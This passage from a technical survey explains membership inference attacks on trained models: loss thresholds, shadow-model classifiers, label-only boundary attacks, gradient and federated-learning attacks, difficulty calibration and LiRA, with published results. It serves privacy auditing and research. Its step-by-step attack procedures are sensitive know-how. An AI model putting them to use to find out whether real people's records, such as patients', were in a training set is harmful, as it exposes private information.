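Parameters with a lower training loss are therefore more likely, and the number *T*, called the temperature, controls how much more likely they are. As *T* approaches zero, training almost always finds the parameters with the lowest loss. A temperature of 1 corresponds to Bayesian learning, in which the density describes how plausible each set of parameters is, given the data. They also assumed that whether one record is a member is independent of whether the others are.

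Now consider one record *z*, and suppose for the moment that the attacker knows all the other members.

1. Adding *z* to the training set adds its loss, ℓ(θ, *z*), to the total. This multiplies the density of each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, *z*)/*T*).
2. Densities have to integrate to one, so we divide by the average of that factor over the models that training could produce without *z*.
3. The result is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely training is to produce θ if *z* is a member than if it is not. Its logarithm is

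(τ(*z*) − ℓ(θ, *z*)) / *T*,

where τ(*z*) = −*T* ln(average of exp(−ℓ(θ′, *z*)/*T*) over models θ′ trained without *z*).

The threshold τ(*z*) is a typical loss on the record *z* for models that were not trained on it, weighted towards the lower values. If the target model's loss is below τ(*z*), the record is more likely to be a member than it was before the attacker looked at the model.

Suppose *T* is 1, and half of the models trained without a patient's record have a loss of 0.2 on it while the other half have a loss of 1.5. Then τ(*z*) is 0.65. If half of the records tested are members, the probability that the patient was a member is 0.61 when the target model's loss is 0.2 and 0.30 when it is 1.5. A lower loss always raises the probability for a given record, but the same loss can give different probabilities for different records. For example, a loss of 0.2 is little evidence of membership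 for an easy record that nearly every model gets right.

An attacker who does not know the other members has to average the resulting probability over all possible training sets. That probability still depends on the target model's parameters only through the model's loss on *z*. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that seeing the parameters does not help an attacker further, but later work on white-box attacks has challenged this. Ordinary training only approximates their assumption, and their theorem covers only the loss that training minimises, not other losses an auditor might prefer.

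If τ(*z*) is the same for every record, the best attack compares each loss with one constant, which is the loss attack. Ranking records by τ − ℓ(θ, *z*) is then the same as ranking them by their loss, lowest first, so the loss AUC is the AUC of the best possible attack. If τ(*z*) varies between records, a shared threshold ignores information that the best attack uses.

How much it wastes depends on the model. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a small network on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and reported these results for attacks on such a network, with the shadow-model figure taken from earlier work:

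| Attack | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy-gap attack | 69.4% |
| Shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues | 73.9% |
| One loss threshold for all records | 77.1% |
| A separate threshold for each record, estimated from 30 shadow models | 77.6% |

The separate thresholds hardly helped, because the estimated thresholds were nearly the same for every image. Later attacks have gained far more from them. Using the full loss instead of only whether the prediction was right helped more here, especially against networks that overfit badly. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy-gap attack was right 76.3% of the time against ResNet-101, a large network, and the loss attack was right 90.4% of the time. With random flipping and cropping of the photographs during training, which reduces overfitting, the figures fell to 65.4% and 68.0%.

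### In what sense are the measures independent of the algorithm?

The loss AUC can be computed from two lists of losses, and the accuracy gap from two lists of right and wrong predictions. Neither requires training an attack model or shadow models. Dodd and colleagues point out that the strongest attacks need tens or hundreds of shadow models, each taking as much compute to train as the target. Neither calculation assumes anything about how the model learned, so both work equally well for decision trees and neural networks. Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumption about training helps to explain why the loss is a good score, but the AUC correctly describes the loss attack whether or not that assumption holds. The AUC also has no units, so it can be used to compare models whose losses are on different scales.

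The AUC depends somewhat on the choice of loss. The negative logarithm of the true label's probability and one minus that probability rank the records in the same order, so they have the same AUC. A score that also uses the probabilities of the other labels may rank them differently. *Better Membership Inference Privacy Measurement through Discrepancy* (2024) compares existing scores with an estimate of the best that any score in a broad class could do. The difference was small for models trained in the standard way on the logarithmic loss, but considerably larger for models trained with a defence against membership inference or with MixUp, which trains on blends of records. To reduce the difference, the paper proposes scores that imitate the training procedure, one for MixUp and one for a defence called RelaxLoss.

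The loss AUC depends heavily on which held-out records serve as non-members. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) studied a language model trained on about 1.2 million medical notes from the MIMIC-III collection. The loss AUC was 0.662 with non-members from MIMIC-III and 0.812 with non-members from i2b2, another collection of medical notes. The model and the source of the members were the same in both tests, so the increase reflects differences between the collections, not additional leakage. The AUC with MIMIC-III non-members rose even more, from 0.662 to 0.915, when the attacker used all of a patient's notes to infer whether that patient was in the training set. An AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports where the non-members came from and what counts as one record.

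Both measures are also averages over records. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 members have lower losses than every non-member, while the other 990 have the same distribution of losses as non-members. The loss AUC is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, which is well within sampling error of 0.5, even though an attacker could identify those 10 members with certainty. Conversely, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) shows that the loss attack can do well on average by recognising non-members, yet be practically useless for identifying members.

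### How researchers and auditing tools use them

Many studies need to measure leakage the same way for every model they compare, and a simple attack has advantages over a strong one for this. *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* compares several training methods with the loss attack because it takes little compute and requires no attack classifier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) relies mostly on a threshold on the model's confidence, because in earlier results this had performed similarly to a neural network trained to recognise members.

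Developers of defences use such attacks as one test among several. In *MIAShield*, Jarin and Eshete (2022) propose splitting the training data among several models and leaving out whichever model was trained on the record being tested. They tested this defence on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, against the threshold attack from the open-source library TensorFlow Privacy, trained attacks, and label-only attacks. Ye and colleagues released their methods in another open-source tool, Privacy Meter. They define leakage as the full curve of true-positive against false-positive rates, which the AUC only summarises.

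In studies of new attacks, the AUC has become a secondary figure. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it for comparison with earlier work, but its main results are the TPR at low FPR and a partial AUC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve where false alarms are rare. Dodd and colleagues instead use the loss AUC as a low-compute substitute for a strong attack. It is meant for developers who regularly retrain a model or choose among many candidates, and who lack the compute to attack each one with shadow models.

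An auditing tool can itself leak membership if it answers outsiders' queries too precisely. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, consider a tool that accepts an attacker's guesses about who was a member, expressed as probabilities, and returns their average logarithmic loss. This is a score for the guesses, not the target model's loss on the records. The attacker can choose the probabilities so that every possible combination of members produces a different score. With two records, guesses of 5/7 and 11/13 are enough:

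| First record | Second record | Score returned |
|---|---|---|
| member | member | 0.252 |
| non-member | member | 0.710 |
| member | non-member | 1.104 |
| non-member | non-member | 1.562 |

One score then reveals both answers. The attacker never queries the target model, so the method works even if the model leaks nothing. With unlimited precision, a single score could reveal the membership of any number of records. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that at the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, an attacker who also receives the AUC of the guesses could learn the membership of about 90 records per query. AUC scores alone can be enough if the attacker can submit repeated queries, and earlier work needed at most two queries per record. An attacker cannot design the guesses in this way when a developer publishes only one rounded loss AUC for a fixed sample.

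## How do attacks recognise members from a model's outputs, labels or internals?

The loss attack compares the probability that the model gives a record's true label with a single threshold. An attacker who sees the probabilities of all the labels has more information, and one who sees only the predicted label has less. An attacker with a copy of the parameters can also calculate how further training on a record would change the model. Researchers have built attacks for each of these situations.

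### Training a classifier on imitations of the target

In the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues, the attacker does not have to know in advance how members' outputs differ from non-members'. A classifier learns the difference from examples. The attacker needs the target's full list of probabilities, the record's true label, and data similar to the target's training data. The attacker also needs either the training algorithm or an account with the commercial service that trained the target. The steps are:

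1. From the similar data, draw several training sets, each with a held-out set of the same size.
2. Train a shadow model on each training set, in the same way as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training set and its held-out set. Mark the first group of outputs "in" and the second "out".
4. Sort these outputs by the true label of the record, and train a separate classifier for each label to distinguish "in" from "out".
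5. Query the target with the record in question, and give its output to the classifier for that record's label.

The separate classifiers matter because the same output can be stronger evidence of membership for one label than for another. If few of the hospital's patients return within thirty days, a readmission model may give "did not return" a probability of 0.95 for nearly every patient who did not return, member or not. A probability of 0.95 for "returned" would be much stronger evidence of membership.

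Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on Google and Amazon services that trained a model on a user's data and let the user query the model but not inspect it. They gave both services 10,000 shopping records divided into 100 types of customer, and trained 20 shadow models for the attack. Half of the records they tested were members.

| Service | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Median precision across customer types |
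|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, default settings | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, more passes over the data | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.84 |

The figures of 94% and 74% are median precisions, although the paper's introduction calls them "accuracy". The attack flagged nearly every member, so a precision of 0.74 means it also flagged about 35% of non-members. Of the two Amazon models, the one with the larger accuracy gap leaked more. The Google model does not fit this pattern, so Shokri and colleagues concluded that more overfitting means more leakage only among models of the same type.

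On three other datasets, the shadow-model attack compares with the accuracy-gap attack as follows.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Accuracy gap | Precision of the accuracy-gap attack | Precision of the shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 5.6 points | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 15.1 points | 0.564 | 0.657 |
| Locations visited in Bangkok | 30 | 32.7 points | 0.598 | 0.678 |

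The model for 100 types of customer has a train-test accuracy gap of 34 points, and the attack on it had an overall precision of 0.935. The location model's gap is almost as large. Two models with nearly the same gap can therefore leak very different amounts to an attacker who sees all the probabilities.

The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker had no real data. Shokri and colleagues first generated shopping records by drawing each feature independently at its frequency in the population, and precision fell from 0.935 to 0.795. They then started from random records and kept only changes that made the target more confident in a chosen label, which took 156 queries per record. Precision with these records was 0.896, but the attack found only 53% of members. It failed almost completely for a few rare types of customer, because the target's training data had too few examples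 of them for the search to find records that the target classified confidently.

### One shadow model, or none

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, showed that an attacker needs much less than this. They trained one shadow model and one classifier for all labels, so the attacker does not need the record's true label. The classifier's only input was the three highest probabilities, in descending order. Against a CIFAR-100 model, this attack had a precision of 0.95 and found 95% of members. The original method, with 10 shadow models and 100 classifiers, had the same precision and found 94%. The CIFAR-100 model was an easy target because its accuracy gap was 78 points, and even the accuracy-gap attack would have had a precision of about 0.82. On Adult, where the gap was 2 points, the simplified attack did about as well as guessing.

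The shadow model did not have to match the target closely. Precision against a network trained on the 100 types of customer was 0.89 with a shadow model of the same design, 0.86 with one about half the size and 0.82 with one about twice the size. A shadow model of a different kind, such as a random forest in place of a neural network, worked poorly. Salem and colleagues solved this by training one shadow model of each common kind and pooling their outputs.

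Their next attacker had no data resembling the target's. Using a shadow model trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic, the attack found 93% of the CIFAR-100 image model's members with a precision of 0.94. The two models do different tasks, but both give one label a very high probability for members and spread the probability more widely for non-members. The attack fails when members do not stand out in the same way in the shadow and target models, as with one trained on MNIST and one trained on shopping records with ten types of customer.

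The last attacker trains no models and answers "member" if the target's highest probability, for whichever label, is above a threshold. No fixed threshold worked on every dataset, so Salem and colleagues queried the target with 1,000 random inputs, such as images made of random pixels, and set the threshold so that only 10% of them exceeded it. Random inputs like these are almost certainly not members. This method worked well on most datasets, and on several of them the AUC of the highest probability was above 0.8.

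This attack uses the model's highest probability instead of the loss, so it doesn't need the true label. When the model classifies a record correctly, its highest probability is the probability of the true label, so both attacks use the same number. When the model confidently chooses a wrong label, the high loss suggests a non-member, but the high probability suggests a member.

### Entropy and confident mistakes

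Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of label *i*, the entropy is

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Members' outputs tend to have lower entropy, so an attacker can answer "member" when the entropy is below a threshold. But Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, point out that entropy, too, ignores the true label. Suppose a model gives three labels the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.11 whether the true label is the first, in which case the model is right, or the second, in which case it is badly wrong.

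They wanted a score that falls when the probability of the true label rises, and rises when the probability of any wrong label rises. Ordinary entropy does neither consistently, because −*p* ln *p* first rises with *p* and then falls. Their modified entropy, for a record with true label *y*, is

−(1 − *p*ᵧ) ln *p*ᵧ − Σ *p*ᵢ ln(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where the sum covers all the wrong labels. In the example, it is 0.0006 if the first label is the true one and 8.39 if the second is.

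With only two labels, the formula reduces to −2(1 − *p*ᵧ) ln *p*ᵧ. This always falls as *p*ᵧ rises, so it ranks records in the same order as the loss and has the same AUC. With more labels, modified entropy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. For example, when the true label has a probability of 0.5, the loss is always 0.69, but the modified entropy is 0.69 if one wrong label has the other 0.5 and 0.35 if fifty wrong labels have 0.01 each.

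Song and Mittal tested these scores on records of hospital stays in Texas, with equal numbers of members and non-members. Ordinary entropy classified 60.2% of records correctly, compared with 64.4% for the accuracy-gap attack, 67.7% for modified entropy and 67.8% for the probability of the true label. On the Bangkok location data, modified entropy reached 78.1% and the true label's probability 76.3%. Including the true label therefore helps a great deal, but including how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels adds little.

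Song and Mittal gained more by setting a separate threshold for each label. Their attacker trains a shadow model and, for each label, chooses the threshold that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members. On the hospital data, this raised the success rate of the attack based on the true label's probability from 64.7% to 67.8%. With one threshold for all labels, that attack had hardly improved on the accuracy-gap attack. The loss AUC also pools all labels, so it misses the differences between them. A developer could compute a separate loss AUC for each label, but with 100 labels and 10,000 training records, each would use only about 100 members.

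These simple thresholds often matched, and sometimes outperformed, a neural network trained to recognise members. The network's success depends on choices such as its size and learning rate. Song and Mittal argue that poor choices led earlier researchers to underestimate leakage, especially when testing defences.

### When the model returns only a label

When Shokri and colleagues reduced the target model's output to a single label, their attack's success rate fell from 92% to 66% on shopping records and from 83% to 73% on hospital records. These lower rates are about the highest that the accuracy-gap attack could achieve against models with the same test accuracy. To get more information, an attacker has to query the model on altered copies of the record.

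Choquette-Choo and colleagues use these queries to estimate the record's distance from the decision boundary, the border between inputs to which the model gives different labels. The distance is useful because it can reflect the model's confidence. In logistic regression, a simple model with two labels, it ranks correctly classified records exactly as the confidence does. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The boundary is where *s* is zero, and a record's distance from it is |*s*|/‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. If ‖*w*‖ is 2, a record labelled with a confidence of 0.95 is at a distance of 1.47, and one labelled with a confidence of 0.60 is at 0.20. Deep networks are not linear, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship because such networks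 are often nearly linear close to the data.

The boundary attack has three steps:

1. Ask the model for the record's label. If it is wrong, the distance counts as zero.
2. If it is right, start from some other input that the model labels differently. Move this input along the boundary towards the record, querying the model at each step, to find a point as close to the record as possible.
3. Answer "member" if the distance between the record and that point is above a threshold chosen on a shadow model.

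A simpler method is to add random noise to the record many times and count how often the label stays correct. On data other than images, with 10,000 queries, this came within four percentage points of attacks that use confidence scores. For images, the attacker can rotate the picture by a few degrees or shift it by a few pixels. Shifting it by one pixel in each direction takes five queries, including one for the original. A classifier trained on a shadow model then uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to decide whether the image was in the training data. This method beat the accuracy-gap attack but not the attacks that use confidence scores. When the target had trained on altered images, it did better than all the others.

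On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the boundary attack did at least as well as a shadow-model attack with access to all the probabilities. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that members lie further from the boundary than non-members. Withholding the probabilities from users therefore means the attacker needs many more queries, but it does not necessarily prevent the attack.

These success rates are averages over equal numbers of members and non-members, on models that overfit badly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members. If such an attack is right 75% of the time, it must also flag about half of the non-members. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, found that existing label-only attacks were ineffective at low false-positive rates. Their own attack does better, but it requires the attacker to plant records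 in the training set. *OSLO* (2024) describes the same weakness and adds that most label-only attacks need many queries.

A device that returns no label can still leak membership through the power it uses. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, measured the power that small processors drew while running a model. Their attack reached AUCs of up to 0.907 and beat a label-only attack in 11 of 16 set-ups.

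### Using gradients

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) studied attackers who have the model's parameters. It first tested attacks that use the values each layer of a network passes to the next, but these values did not help. Against AlexNet, an image classifier, an attack using the final probabilities was right 74.6% of the time, and adding the outputs of the two layers before them did not change that figure. Early layers detect general features, such as edges, that are much the same for members and non-members, and most of what the later layers reveal is also in the final output.

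Nasr and colleagues had more success with gradients. The gradient of a record's loss is a list with one number for each parameter, which measures how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. Training adjusts the parameters until the average gradient over the training records is close to zero. If the network fits its training set well, each member's own gradient is usually small too, while a non-member's can still be large. They trained a neural network to recognise members from these gradients, together with the target's outputs, the loss and the true label. For CIFAR-100, they assumed the attacker already knew half of the 50,000 training records and wanted to identify the rest.

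Nasr and colleagues attacked networks that other people had trained and published. DenseNet was right on 100% of its training images and 82% of others. An attack on its outputs was right 67.7% of the time, and one on its gradients 74.3%. (The paper's introduction gives 54.5% for the output attack, which makes the advantage of gradients look much larger than in the results table.) The gradient attack was right only 64.3% of the time against ResNet, which had an accuracy gap of 16 points, compared with DenseNet's 18. Nasr and colleagues suspect that DenseNet leaked more because it had 25.6 million parameters, compared with ResNet's 1.7 million.

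Gradients partly overlap with the loss in what they reveal. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient for the last layer's weights depends only on the errors in the output probabilities and the values that enter that layer, and its size is the product of their sizes. This gradient therefore largely repeats what the output reveals. It was more useful to the attack than any other layer's gradient, but against AlexNet it gave a success rate of 75.1%, barely above the 74.6% from the outputs alone. Adding the gradients of three earlier layers made almost no difference.

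*LeakBoost*, a 2026 attack, changes the input before using the gradients. It turns random noise into an image with nearly the same inner activations as the candidate by minimising a perceptual loss, which measures the difference between the two images' activations. This raised AUCs from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88.

### Attacks during shared training

Access to parameters is routine in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every participant trains the current model on its own records and sends the new parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back, so an attacker who takes part sees many versions of the model.

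Nasr and colleagues simulated this with four participants and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. A server that only observed the updates correctly told members from non-members 79.2% of the time. One of the participants, who saw only the averages, did so 72.2% of the time. The server's attack was much more accurate with later rounds than with early ones. In the same experiment with AlexNet, its success rate was 57.4% when it used five rounds from the first 25, and 85.1% with five rounds between the 100th and the 300th.

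The attacker can also interfere with training by changing the parameters it sends to the others so as to raise the loss on the record in question. If another participant has that record, its next round of training sharply lowers the loss again. If nobody has it, training does not directly correct the change. This method raised the server's success rate against DenseNet to 82.1% and the attacking participant's to 76.7%. When the server also stopped sending one participant the others' updates, so that averaging no longer diluted the traces of that participant's records, the server's success rate reached 87.3%.

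### Do parameters reveal more than the loss?

According to the theorem of Sablayrolles and colleagues, the best attack on a finished model needs only the loss. Federated learning does not contradict this, because the attacker there sees many versions of the model and can alter them. The results on finished models seem to contradict it, but the gradient attack may have done better only because the attack on the outputs was weak. Song and Mittal tested this possibility by making better use of the outputs. They attacked the same kinds of models with a threshold on the true label's probability, set separately for each label, and compared their success rates with those Nasr and colleagues had reported.

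| Model | Accuracy-gap attack | Neural network using outputs | Threshold for each label | Neural network using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, 100 types of customer | 59.5% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 73.4% |
| Texas hospital stays | 64.4% | 63.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% |

The advantage of gradients almost disappears on the hospital records and CIFAR-100, but remains about six points on the shopping records. Much, but not all, of the apparent benefit of using the parameters therefore came from comparing the gradient attack with an attack that made poor use of the outputs.

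The theorem assumes that the probability of ending training with particular parameters depends only on their total training loss, an assumption that is also open to question. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, does not work like this. At each step, it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of records and moves the parameters by an amount that does not shrink to zero. The parameters therefore keep moving around the point with the lowest loss near the end of training.

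The disagreement is mainly about the shape of this cloud. The disturbances from random batches are stronger in directions where the loss rises steeply, which makes the cloud roughly round. Equally likely parameters are therefore about equally far from the centre, even if their losses differ. Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that equally likely parameters have equal losses. That would be true if the disturbances were equally strong in every direction, because the cloud would then stretch furthest in directions where the loss rises slowly.

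Adding a record to the training set moves the centre of the cloud slightly, from θ₀ to θ₁. An attacker can therefore ask which centre the target's parameters θ are closer to, by computing

‖θ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ − θ₁‖².

A positive result suggests that the record was a member. The attacker does not know either centre, but can estimate the distances from the slope and curvature of the loss. Let *g* be the gradient of the record's loss at θ, and *G* the sum of the other members' gradients divided by the number of records, *n*. Let *H* be the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. If the loss is shaped like a bowl near the centre, then θ − θ₀ is *H*⁻¹*G* and θ − θ₁ is *H*⁻¹(*G* + *g*/*n*). The difference between the squared distances is

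−(1/*n*) × [2(*H*⁻¹*G*)·(*H*⁻¹*g*) + ‖*H*⁻¹*g*‖²/*n*].

This quantity is positive when training on the record has moved the parameters away from where they would be after training on the other members alone. It depends on gradients and curvature, so the attacker cannot compute it from the record's loss. Suri and colleagues add a term for the loss and two small corrections, and call the result the Inverse Hessian Attack.

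They compared it with the loss attack and with LiRA, a calibrated attack, which they ran with 127 shadow models. The targets were small models trained on shopping records, MNIST digits relabelled as odd or even, and FashionMNIST clothing images. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Loss attack | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, 100 types of customer | 0.531; 0.00% | 0.644; 0.98% | 0.703; 7.52% |
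| MNIST, odd or even | 0.500; 0.09% | 0.568; 0.63% | 0.542; 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.507; 0.10% | 0.578; 0.63% | 0.594; 0.89% |

The new attack did much better than LiRA on the shopping records, slightly better on FashionMNIST and slightly worse on MNIST. The shopping model's loss AUC of 0.531 would have suggested that it hardly leaked.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the Inverse Hessian Attack needs every other training record to compute *G*, and does far worse without them. To test whether this explained its success, Suri and colleagues gave the same information to an attack that uses only losses. For each of 1,000 shopping records, they trained 100 models on all the other members and compared the target model's loss on the record with the losses of those 100 models. The AUC was 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the Inverse Hessian Attack on the same kind of model. They conclude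 that the advantage comes from the parameters themselves. However, ordinary LiRA had an AUC of 0.767 without knowledge of the other members. The loss-based attack therefore did not make the best use of the extra information, and a better one might match the Inverse Hessian Attack. Suri and colleagues say that they do not know how far the best attack with parameters exceeds the best attack without them.

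There is better evidence that the parameters reveal something different. At an FPR of about 30%, LiRA found 65% of members and the Inverse Hessian Attack 64%, but the two gave the same answer for only 44% of members. Together they therefore flagged about 93% of members, but also about 49% of non-members. Answering "member" whenever either attack does would give an advantage of about 0.44, compared with 0.35 for each attack alone.

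Suri and colleagues' theory assumes that removing one record hardly changes the curvature or the lowest achievable loss. They expect this to be false for outliers, which are often the most exposed records. The theory also breaks down if the lowest achievable loss is zero, because the cloud then shrinks to a point. For a developer who audits a model, the main obstacle is computation. The network for the shopping records had a single hidden layer of 32 units and about 22,500 parameters, yet its Hessian has about 500 million entries. An approximation that avoids computing the whole matrix gave nearly identical results but took 85 seconds per record.

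## Why do the strongest attacks judge each record against its own expected loss?

A loss of 0.02 can be good evidence of membership for one record and almost none for another. The hospital's readmission model might give a healthy thirty-year-old with a minor operation a loss that low whether or not the patient was in the training set. The loss attack uses the same threshold for everyone, so it first flags patients like this, whose outcomes are easy to predict. The strongest attacks compare each record's loss with other models' losses on the same record.

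### What the lowest losses reveal

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues measured how badly a shared loss threshold can fail. They trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The network classified 92% of unseen images correctly and had a train-test accuracy gap of 8 points. The loss attack was right about 60% of the time, which suggests a moderate leak, but it could not reliably identify members. Only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% of losses were members, while every image in the highest 1% was a non-member. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.1% of non-members, the attack found 0% of members, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

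A high loss is good evidence that an image was not in the training set, because the network fits nearly all of its training images. A very low loss is much weaker evidence that an image was in the set, because the network also gives very low losses to many images it was not trained on. Among the lowest losses, the order depends mostly on how easy each image is to classify.

Carlini and colleagues also trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses of individual images, separating the models trained with an image from those trained without it. The images differed in how high the loss was when the image was absent and how low it became when the image was present. Some unusual images had high losses when absent and very low ones when present, so their membership was easy to recognise. Some typical images had similar losses either way, so no single loss threshold suits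 both kinds.

### Subtracting the loss on other models

Sablayrolles and colleagues' theorem already implied that the best threshold differs between records, but in their own tests separate thresholds hardly helped. Two years later, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* that the main benefit of adjusting for each record's difficulty is fewer false alarms. Their attacker trains one or more reference models on similar data and subtracts the record's average loss on those models from its loss on the target model. If the target model's loss is 0.1 and the reference models average 0.1, the record is merely easy to predict. If the reference models average 2.0, the record is more likely to be a member.

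Calibration with a single reference model raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a small dataset of credit applicants. On CIFAR-100, where the accuracy gap was 56 points and the loss attack already had an AUC of 0.911, calibration lowered it slightly, to 0.903. The paper's abstract says that false positives fall "without a loss in accuracy", but in its results table the share of correct answers falls from 71.2% to 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.1% to 82.9% on CIFAR-100.

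An attacker who has the target's parameters can avoid training a reference model from scratch. Watson and colleagues made one by training a copy of the target further on other data, which raises the loss on some of its original training records. This gave an AUC of 0.708 on CIFAR-10, keeping a little over half of the improvement.

When Carlini and colleagues compared earlier attacks under the same conditions, the attacks with the best average performance were not the ones that identified members reliably. The table gives each attack's balanced accuracy, followed by its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

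| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 59.4%; 0.0% | 78.0%; 0.0% |
| Shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues | 59.6%; 0.3% | 74.5%; 1.6% |
| A threshold for each label (Song and Mittal) | 59.5%; 0.1% | 77.3%; 1.4% |
| A threshold for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3%; 1.7% | 69.1%; 7.4% |
| Subtracting the average reference loss (Watson and colleagues) | 59.1%; 1.3% | 70.1%; 5.4% |
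| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5%; 2.2% | 54.5%; 4.7% |

The attack of Long and colleagues makes no confident guess about 90% of the records, so its average success is poor, but it finds more CIFAR-10 members at a low FPR than any other attack in the table. Setting a separate threshold for each record lowers the balanced accuracy but finds 1.7% of CIFAR-10 members at a low FPR, while the loss attack finds none. Training shadow models is not enough by itself. Shokri and colleagues used them to learn what members' outputs look like in general, and their attack has nearly the same weakness as the loss attack.

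Subtracting a reference loss introduces new errors. Suppose a non-member has a loss of 2 on the target model and 5 on the reference model. The difference of 3 suggests membership, although a loss of 2 would be high for a member. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found that calibration does raise the scores of some non-members with medium or large losses in this way. Calibration can also miss easy members, because their losses are low on both models and the difference is close to zero. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore train a small classifier on the original score, the calibrated score, the record's label and a measure of how many similar records there are. The attack needs one shadow model and one reference model. At low FPRs it found up to four times as many members as other calibrated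 attacks, and they report results similar to those of LiRA, which needs far more models.

### An exact test for each record

Subtracting an average ignores how much the losses vary. A loss one unit below the average is unusual if the reference models' losses hardly differ, but not if they are widely spread. Ye and colleagues use the whole distribution. For an FPR of 5%, their attacker trains many reference models without the record and sets the record's threshold so that 5% of those models have a lower loss on it. The attacker can therefore choose the FPR before testing any records. In most earlier studies, researchers tried every threshold on records whose membership they already knew, which a real attacker cannot do.

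Part of the remaining uncertainty arises because a record's loss also depends on which similar records were in the training set. Ye and colleagues tried to reduce this uncertainty by distillation, training the reference models on other records labelled with the target's own output probabilities. They also tested an idealised attacker who knows every training record except the one being tested and trains the reference models on exactly those records. The target models were trained on shopping records with 100 types of customer, and the test used 500 members and 500 non-members.

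| Where the threshold comes from | Members found at an FPR of about 5% | Members found at an FPR of about 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The target's losses on other people's records | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| Reference models' losses on the same record | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| Distilled models' losses on the same record | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| Models trained on all the other members | 81.6% | 96.8% |

The loss attack in the first row, at 5%, barely beats guessing. The last row is much higher than the others, so most of these members left a detectable trace that the realistic attacks missed. Knowing the other members does not always help this much. Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to a loss-based attack, and it did worse than ordinary LiRA.

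The exact test needs many reference models. With 100, the lowest FPR that the attacker can set directly is 1%, and an FPR of 0.1% takes 1,000. To set a lower FPR than the number of models allows, the attacker has to guess the shape of the distribution below the lowest loss that any reference model produced.

### The Likelihood Ratio Attack, step by step

LiRA makes that guess with a Gaussian curve, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. It also uses models trained with the record, not just models trained without it. The attack of Carlini and colleagues has five steps:

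1. Train *N* shadow models on random subsets of the available data, chosen so that each record is in half of the subsets. With 256 models, 128 have trained on any given record and 128 have not. The same models serve for all the records.
2. For one record, take the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the true label, and convert it to a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the logits from the models trained with the record, and do the same for the models trained without it.
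4. Compute the target's logit *x* for the record, and the height of each Gaussian curve at *x*. For a curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the height is exp(−(*x* − μ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve by the height of the "without" curve. This is the likelihood ratio. Answer "member" if it is above a threshold.

Statisticians have known since 1933 that, in a test between two fully specified hypotheses, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true-positive rate at any given FPR. LiRA only approximates this optimal test, because it reduces the model to one number per record and estimates both curves from a limited number of shadow models.

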